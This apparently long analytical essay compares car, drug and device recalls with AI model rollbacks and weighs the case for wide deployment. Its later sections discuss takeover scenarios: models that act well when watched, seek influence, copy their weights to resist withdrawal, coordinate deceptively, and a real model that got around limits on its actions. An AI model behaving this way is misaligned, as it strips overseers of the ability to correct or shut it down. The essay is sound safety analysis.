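From 2002, General Motors sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine, power steering and airbags. By 2005, GM's engineers had reports of cars stalling on the road, but they classed this as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety defect and turned down proposals to fix it. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. Colleagues who later investigated crashes could not understand why newer cars had fewer of them, until an expert working for a dead driver's family discovered the change. GM recalled about 2.6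 million cars in early 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The Takata airbag recalls show how long a recall can last once a company or regulator has decided on it. Takata's inflators contained a chemical that broke down in heat and humidity, so an airbag could explode and throw metal at the driver. One burst in a Honda in 2004. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008, and the nationwide recall followed in 2015. The full American recall covers about 67 million airbags. In July 2020, nearly 16 million still needed replacing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

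Takata and its competitors could not make replacement parts fast enough, so the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave priority to older cars and those in hot, humid places. Many of these cars were up to 20 years old and had changed owners. Mercedes-Benz repaired only 12% of its cars with Takata airbags within five quarters, compared with 70% in its other recalls.

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) puts major manufacturers' average completion rate at 61% after five quarters, for recalls between 2010 and 2022. The figure excludes scrapped and exported cars and relies on manufacturers' data that NHTSA can't check. Owners had roughly 80% of cars repaired when a repair was available within 60 days of the manufacturer's report to the agency, but only about 50% when it took a year. Delay may discourage owners, but the slowest repairs may also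 have involved the oldest cars. NHTSA's figures on age are puzzling. Its text says that completion rates fall with age, but its table shows a lower rate for recalls whose oldest cars were four to nine years old (34%) than for those with cars of ten years or more (63%).

A recall that repairs 61% of cars in 15 months fixes about 6% of the remaining cars each month. If repairs continued at that pace, the total harm after the recall would be the same as if every car had stayed unrepaired for 16 months and then been repaired. That is longer than the equivalent of ten months for the flawed open-weight model in the earlier example. But car manufacturers at least know which cars they sold and must write to the owners.

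### Recalls by software update

When the fault is in software, a carmaker can sometimes repair every vehicle remotely. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also owns all the affected cars, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to install an update.

In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely released a new version of its driving software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the dates:

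- On 22 September, Waymo recorded the first known case.
- In October, its engineers identified the behaviour and wrote a correction.
- On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 cars.
- On 2 December, its safety board decided to hold a recall.

Waymo had repaired every car before the formal recall began. The same was true of an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles, which Waymo filed in May 2025 for software that predated a November 2024 release (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). The filing date is therefore not a meaningful starting point for measuring how long a withdrawal took.

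The last car was updated about nine weeks after the wide release, and no car hit anyone because of this behaviour. But a year later NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA had asked a similar question about Tesla in 2024, after a recall updated the Autopilot software in two million cars and some of them still crashed.

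Waymo's cars have had even more trouble with closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, six of them drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June, and had updated all 3,871 cars by 29 June (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

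From 1 October to 6 November, Waymo had eight more incidents in closed lanes. It updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars drove into lanes closed for construction (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles, and it still had no final repair at the end of the month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

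Each update reached the whole fleet within two weeks, but the cars kept making similar mistakes. Waymo may have fixed only one of several causes. The June updates were supposed to help the cars recognise closed construction zones, but cones, signs and police cars can close a lane in more arrangements than a company can test.

Waymo restricted where its cars could go more quickly than it could repair them. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep all 3,791 cars away from roads likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent repair when it filed the recall on 6 May (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

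### Philips breathing machines

In June 2021, Philips recalled ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing during sleep. Foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and patients could then inhale pieces of it or chemicals it gave off. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide.

FDA inspectors concluded that Philips had known about the problem since at least 30 October 2015, nearly six years before the recall, according to a summary by the Disability Visibility Project (2022). MedTech Dive reported that in 2018 Philips told technicians to replace the foam in some ventilators at set intervals but didn't tell the FDA. Philips said it had not considered the instruction a correction at the time.

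Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam in its recalled breathing machines, none of which involved an injury. From then until September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 reports of deaths (FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*). More than 48,000 of them arrived in three months of 2022.

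The recall gave patients a reason to report illnesses they had not previously connected with the machine, and many people who use such machines are already ill. The rise in reports therefore can't mean that the machines had become thousands of times as dangerous. The FDA warns that reports like these can't usually show how often a device causes harm, or whether it does at all. Philips later concluded from its own tests that the foam was unlikely to cause appreciable harm, but the FDA considered those tests inadequate. The 30 reports from before the recall were clearly too few, however. ProPublica reported that Philips had received thousands more complaints by then and had not passed them on.

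Philips planned to repair or replace the machines within about a year. In April 2023, the FDA objected that customers had received considerably fewer than the 2.46 million devices and repair kits that Philips advertised, because the total included kits sent to Philips's own workshops. In some repaired ventilators, the replacement foam could also come loose and block the air. In April 2024, nearly three years after the recall, a court order set out how Philips would compensate or supply the remaining patients.

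Patients could not always stop using a recalled machine while they waited, because going without treatment was a serious risk for some of them and similar machines from other companies were in short supply until 2023. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can usually open another one the same day.

The Philips case took longer than most, but serious device recalls are generally slow. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress, examined 3,934 recalls that began in the five years to September 2024. Manufacturers started all of them voluntarily, and the FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992. The most serious recalls that the FDA had closed took an average of 632 working days, or about two and a half years. On average, manufacturers finished their work in roughly a year and a half, and the FDA, which was short of staff, took another 263 working days to close the file.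 Most of the 3,934 recalls were still open, so the final average will probably be longer.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with two AI incidents: OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and Anthropic's routing fault. Several of the dates rely on the company's own account of when it understood the problem.

| Case | Exposed | Detection time | Decision time | Withdrawal time | Share reached |
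|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | over 80 million patients | about 18 months | nearly 4 years | sales stopped at once | unknown for tablets already at home |
| GM ignition switch | 2.6 million cars | 2 to 3 years | about 9 years | over a year | 56% of vehicles in all GM's 2014 recalls after five quarters |
| Takata airbags (US) | about 67 million airbags | about 4 years | 4 years to the first recall, 11 to the nationwide one | over 5 years | about three quarters by July 2020 |
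| Philips machines | 15 million devices | unclear; Philips knew by October 2015 | nearly 6 years | nearly 3 years or more | no reliable figure |
| Waymo and school buses | 3,067 cars | 2 to 6 weeks | up to 4 weeks | 18 days | 100%, but the update may not have worked |
| GPT-4o update | about 500 million weekly users | about 3 days | hours | 1 to 2 days | all ChatGPT users |
| Anthropic routing fault | about 30% of Claude Code users, others unknown | about 4 weeks | a few days at most | up to 12 days | 100% on Anthropic's own service |

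Vioxx, Takata and the GM switch are famous partly because they went so badly, and the two AI incidents are known in detail because the companies chose to publish accounts of them, so the cases are not a random sample. The AI faults that took longest to find, such as bad answers to people in distress, would more closely resemble the cases in the upper half of the table.

Physical products and software differ most clearly in how long they take to withdraw. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 within five hours of a government order, and no carmaker could collect two million cars in that time. Vioxx is an exception among the physical products. Merck could end the harm by stopping sales because patients would soon run out of tablets. Open-weight models, like cars, can't be withdrawn quickly.

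In the Vioxx, GM and Philips cases, deciding to act took longer than any other stage, and faster technology would not have shortened it much. Staff at GM and Philips had the reports but classified the problem as one that required no action, and Merck had an alternative explanation for its trial results. An AI developer that treats a pattern of complaints as a matter of tone could lose time in the same way, although its delay would be as long as theirs only if it left the flaw in place for years.

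AI products reach people much faster, however. Vioxx gained about 1.25 million patients a month on average. At that pace, around 22 million people would have taken it by the time the VIGOR results appeared, though the true number was probably lower because sales were still growing. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update in two days to a service with over 20 times as many users, before it had recognised that anything was wrong. Vioxx patients took the drug for weeks or years, though, while a ChatGPT user might have received only a few flattering answers.

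### What drug regulators can measure

A drug company has to test a new medicine on people before selling it. It usually assigns patients at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, then follows their health. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients can still miss a side effect that strikes fewer than one in 1,000. But the trial measures patients' health, while OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o mainly measured what users liked.

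Doctors and insurers also keep records that connect a prescription with later illness, and researchers used such records to reconstruct the rise in heart attacks among Vioxx users. An AI provider can count exposure more exactly than a drug company can, because its servers log every request, but it has no record of what happened to the user afterwards.

Companies must report suspected injuries from drugs and devices to the FDA, even if nobody has proved the cause. The agency receives between two and four million device reports a year. By contrast, the AI incident laws in California and New York cover almost only catastrophes.

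These reporting systems miss many problems. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that health workers and patients fail to report over 90% of serious drug reactions. Philips was legally required to report problems with its breathing machines throughout the period in which it sent the FDA only 30 reports. A similar duty for chatbots would give regulators a place to start looking, though it would also produce many reports from people who were already unwell and had heard about a possible cause, like those the FDA received about the breathing machines after 2021.

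### Whether AI failures are comparable with a defective drug or airbag

Comparing the number of people who used a flattering chatbot with the number who took Vioxx may seem misleading. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which can kill, while most wrong answers from a chatbot waste a few minutes.

The Vioxx figures support this objection. The four-day flaw in the earlier example produced 10,000 harmful answers. Even if every one had caused an injury as serious as a heart attack, the total would be less than 1% of the trial-based estimate of 1.3 million for Vioxx, and roughly a tenth of Graham's estimate for the United States alone. If the flaw had lasted 64 months, as long as Vioxx was on the market, it would have produced about 4.9 million harmful answers. More than a quarter of them would have had to cause a serious injury to match the trial-based estimate.

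The comparison with airbags is less clear because a defective airbag rarely hurts anyone. Takata's airbags have killed 28 people in the United States by NHTSA's count, or one for every 2.4 million under recall. A chatbot that killed people at this rate per message would cause more than 1,000 deaths on a day with 2.5 billion messages, and nothing suggests that any chatbot comes close. But an airbag stays in a car for years, so a user may be a fairer unit than a message. At one death per 2.4 million users, a chatbot with 1.2 billion users would cause 500 deaths in total. Nobody has the data to say whether the true figure for any chatbot is higher or lower.

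The objection also applies mainly to chatbots. Waymo's driving software is an AI system, and a failure can send a car through a construction site at speed. The GAO audit cites an insulin pump whose software calculates each dose from continuous glucose readings. If a manufacturer used a flawed model for that calculation, a wrong dose could be as dangerous as a defective drug, and a software update could deliver the flaw to every compatible pump at once.

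## Whether wide deployment gives earlier warning or less time to act

A model's rare faults, like a drug's rare side effects, often appear only after many people have used it. OpenAI therefore treats release as a way to learn about dangers early. Critics reply that wide release puts a flaw into millions of conversations, and into other companies' software, before anybody understands it. Which side is right depends on whether the harm builds up over many interactions, can result from a single misuse or action, or comes from a fault that stays hidden until conditions change.

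### Learning from release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published three months after ChatGPT's launch, argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one because it gives governments and the public time to see the effects and make rules while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of release could shift, for example if releases helped criminals too much, and that it would then change its plans.

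OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, bases its case for deployment on the view that AGI will be one step in a series of models. Developers can then learn from each model how to make the next one safe, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrived in a sudden jump, earlier models would teach developers little about it, and the best preparation would be to practise caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back GPT-2 in 2019. The case for deployment therefore holds only if the next model fails in similar ways to the current one. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

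Recent incidents support the claim that users find faults that tests miss. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed OpenAI's tests. Anthropic said it was able to find the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 because users sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples. Its staff had not reproduced the faults at first, and some were using a different build from the public one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards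 caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious problem in the following weeks.

OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it does show that use reveals problems that tests miss. But the company learned all this from limited use by its own staff, so the case supports a small release with a pause at the first sign of trouble at least as well as it supports a release to a billion people.

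OpenAI also expects society to adapt. Its *Built for broad benefit* compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies built protections such as seat belts. Such adaptation can take decades. More than half of American families owned a car by the end of the 1920s, but federal rules did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 document favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. That would be a poor rule for a serious flaw, which can justify withdrawing a model well before the evidence is conclusive. But the document also says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, so the dispute is partly about which principle OpenAI would follow under commercial pressure.

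### New versions and growing dependence

A developer that learns from how people use its models needs time to study each one before releasing the next. OpenAI released seven new numbered versions in the 411 days from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 in September 2026, or one every 59 days on average. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 within 54 days in the spring of 2026. The table compares OpenAI's average interval with how long earlier incidents took to detect.

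| Flaw | Detection time | Number of 59-day intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | about 3 days | 0.05 |
| Claude Code caching bug | up to 15 days | up to 0.25 |
| Anthropic's routing fault | about 4 weeks | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1's mentions of goblins | about 4 months to find the cause | about 2 |
| Poor answers to people in distress | nearly 15 months | between 7 and 8 |

Developers found most of these faults well within one interval. The exceptions are the goblins, which looked harmless, and the poor answers to people in distress, which were the most serious flaw in the table. At today's pace of releases, a flaw that took 15 months to find could pass through seven more versions, each of which might change it or add a new one. Six days after repairing the caching bug, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added the prompt line that became the next fault. It has since promised "soak periods"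 for changes that might make the model less capable. A soak period usually means watching a change in limited use for a while before extending it.

New versions can also make a flaw easier to notice, as GPT-5.4 did with the goblins. But by the time OpenAI found the cause, it was already training GPT-5.5.

People outside the companies have even less time. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the main text and reasoning models released by seven developers. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In the first half of 2026 there were 23 releases, or about one every eight days. At that rate, an outside group that needed four weeks to examine a model would see three or four new ones released before it finished.

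Meanwhile, people come to rely on the models. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case in which people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Today's businesses are far from that point, but many already fail to replace a retired model on time. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, deep dependence will take longer to develop than ChatGPT's user numbers suggest.

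### Harm that grows with use

For a flaw that does a little harm each time it appears, more users mean an earlier warning. Suppose a developer notices a flaw after 1,000 harmful answers and needs two more days to decide and withdraw the model. The total harm is:

**harmful answers = answers needed to notice + (harmful answers per day × days to decide and withdraw)**

The table applies this to two services with one harmful answer per million messages.

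| | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 2.5 million | 2.5 billion |
| Time until the developer notices | 400 days | about 10 hours |
| Harmful answers by then | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers in the next two days | 5 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,005 | 6,000 |
| Time from warning to a million harmful answers if nobody acts | about 1,100 years | about 400 days |

The large service has 1,000 times as many messages but only six times as many harmful answers, so each of its users is much safer. Wide use shortens the time between the warning and a very large total of harmful answers from centuries to about 400 days, which is still plenty of time for a developer that can withdraw a model in two days.

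This calculation assumes that the developer will notice the flaw once enough failures have occurred. OpenAI took three days to recognise that GPT-4o was flattering users, even though ChatGPT was receiving well over a billion messages a day. Once a service has enough users to reveal a flaw clearly, adding more increases the harm without helping the developer notice sooner.

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) sets out more exactly when a developer can afford to learn from mistakes. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions can do serious damage, and only average behaviour over a long period matters. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always acts as intended, within a limit proportional to:

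**ρ × k × √T**

Here *ρ* is the most harm a single decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions the model makes before the developer can retrain it on the latest data, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the limit on loss per decision falls over time. Christiano gives reasons to expect neural networks to stay within such a limit but does not prove that they will.

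If a model makes ten times as many decisions a day and retraining still takes as many days, *k* and *T* both increase tenfold over the same period. The limit on total loss then rises about 32-fold, and the limit on loss per decision rises about threefold. The actual loss could be much lower, but retraining needs to get faster as a model spreads to keep the guarantee as strong.

Harm that builds up slowly can become very serious if nobody recognises it. The first of two scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) involves AI systems that pursue whatever people can easily measure. A police force that relies on such systems to reduce complaints might suppress the complaints instead of the crime. Warnings would become rarer as the problem grew, and there might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone wrong. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o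 was a mild case of pursuing what is easy to measure.

### Harm from a single action

When one failure can be a disaster, fast adoption shortens the time to act more than it speeds up detection. The flaw discussed earlier causes a minor incident once in 10 million messages and a disastrous one once in 10 billion, so on average 1,000 minor incidents occur for every disaster, however many people use the model. With more users, the same number of warnings arrives in a shorter period, which leaves less time to act before a disaster.

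Suppose the developer recognises the flaw after ten minor incidents and needs two more days to stop it.

| | 1% of traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 25 million | 2.5 billion |
| Time to ten minor incidents | 4 days | about 1 hour |
| Total time in service | 6 days | about 2 days |
| Chance of a disaster first | 1.5% | 40% |

The full release reveals the flaw four days sooner but is about 27 times as likely to cause a disaster before the developer can stop it. A developer that starts with 1% of its traffic and waits a week gets nearly all the benefit of the warning with little of the risk. This works only if the minor incidents come from the same flaw as the disaster and somebody recognises them.

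Deliberate misuse may produce no visible minor incidents, because the people who benefit from it don't report it. How fast ordinary people adopt a model hardly affects this risk, because a determined attacker can use a public model on its first day. Restricting who gets access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, protects people better than slow adoption would.

OpenAI accepts that its general approach has limits for such dangers. Its 2025 safety document says it may offer some future models only to trusted users, or release technologies that an AI developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contrasts a future in which AI spreads like earlier technologies, so that society can adapt, with one in which superintelligence spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. It also says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly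 align and control them". A developer following this rule would have to work out how to align and control such a system before release, rather than learning how from its users.

Until then, OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards, all of which would have to fail for an accident to happen. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this protection depends on how correlated the failures are. If the same unusual request gets past the model's training, the filter and the monitor, three layers may give little more protection than one.

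### Faults that stay hidden until conditions change

Identical copies of a model may also fail together, with no small failures beforehand. The second scenario in *What failure looks like* explains how this could happen:

1. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence for itself may also perform well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence.
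2. People correct the small failures they see, so the remaining systems behave well in ordinary conditions.
3. Organisations hand over more work, until society could not recover if many systems failed at once.
4. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack makes some systems fail. Their failures worsen the crisis, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for.

Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

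Wider deployment may not give earlier warning of a flaw. Suppose 1,000 companies use copies of the same model, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail every month and people soon notice. But suppose the copies fail only under a shared condition, such as a major cyberattack, that has a 1% chance of occurring each month. The average is still ten failures a month, but there is a 55% chance of five years without any, and when the condition does occur, all 1,000 copies fail together. Deploying a million copies would not bring the first warning any sooner. More users do give earlier warning of flaws triggered by local conditions, such as an unusual request or a rare type of customer, because some users will encounter those conditions early.

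The influence-seeking part of the scenario is more speculative than the chain of failures. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have an incentive to prevent one. Every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, he wrote, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that AI systems might gain more from a catastrophe than from following the rules, especially if they expected people to take their influence back. Dai gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo answered that coordination would be difficult for systems as powerful as today's companies but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

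Ngo's objection does not apply to systems that fail without having any aim. Software that manages deliveries, loans and electricity could make bad decisions in a crisis because its training data contained nothing like it.

Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) argues that advanced AI systems will probably be very similar, because training costs so much more than running copies that most organisations will use an existing model or imitate one. If that model had learned to deceive its developers and they had missed it, the copies could coordinate and turn against people at once, when it was too late to recover.

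One reply was that companies fine-tune models for different tasks, which could change how far each one acts as intended. Another was that less capable systems would attempt smaller deceptions, such as tricking a chief executive out of a company's money, and get caught. A third participant objected that if AI systems learn to deceive people and judge their own chances before they are able to take control, they might make no serious attempt to do so until they could succeed. The participants also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Some required deaths or large losses, while others would accept a laboratory result that convinced most experts.

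Evidence since then supports both views. People noticed OpenAI's long-running model taking unwanted actions while it was in limited use, as those who expected small warnings would predict. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the old assumption of no meaningful warnings looks weaker now, partly because AI's abilities are so uneven, but that almost nobody is planning how to respond to a warning. But models increasingly recognise tests, so a developer might not see behaviour that a model shows only when it finds no sign of being checked.

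The speed of adoption matters for hidden faults mainly because it determines how much depends on AI when conditions change. Suppose the shared condition would do limited damage while few organisations rely on the model but would cause a catastrophe once most do. The chance that the condition occurs and exposes the fault before most organisations rely on the model is 91% if that dependence takes 20 years to develop, but 38% if it takes four.

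This assumes that the fault persists across versions and that the condition is equally likely every month. If influence-seeking systems behaved well until society depended on them, slow adoption would not make them fail earlier, but it would still give researchers more time to look for the fault by other means.

### The best case for each side

Supporters of wide deployment can argue that holding back a release doesn't stop a company from developing stronger models. If the public and governments had never used the weaker ones, their first experience of AI would be with much more capable models, and only a few companies would know what was coming. Some problems also appear only when a large part of society uses AI. A trial on 1% of users can reveal wrong answers, but not what happens to schools when most pupils have a chatbot. The flattery in GPT-4o led OpenAI to add tests that it can apply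 to more capable models, and discovering the same weakness in a model that ran businesses would have been worse.

People who want slower deployment can accept most of this and still object to the speed. A developer can learn most of what it needs to know about wrong or harmful answers from the first few million users. After that, each additional user reveals less but adds just as much exposure to any flaw, and the model becomes harder to withdraw as companies build on it. A developer that waits too long can still release the model later, whereas one that releases it too early may cause harm that nobody can undo. Delay can also do harm, since a useful medical model might save lives in the meantime, but for a model that could cause a catastrophe, the harm from delay would have to be very large to justify the risk of early release.

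### What a fast rollback shows

OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within five hours of a government order. These cases are good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted chatbot quickly once someone decides it should.

These two withdrawals are weak evidence about controlling a more capable system, because neither model did anything to prevent its withdrawal. A system trying to stay in service might hide its fault, copy its weights to other computers or make itself hard to replace. It might also do its damage in minutes, before anyone discussed a rollback. Christiano adds in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the world could become hard for people to understand when AI systems are numerous, fast and expert in their fields. People who deploy an AI system now often have to understand it well, but AI may take over deployment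 too.

OpenAI's long-running model is a slightly harder test, because it had got around some limits on its actions, yet the company could still pause it. But only a limited group was using it, under supervision. Even so, some of its work had become public, and other people had used that work before OpenAI could take it down.

A withdrawal can also fail simply because people don't want it, as happened with GPT-4o in August 2025.
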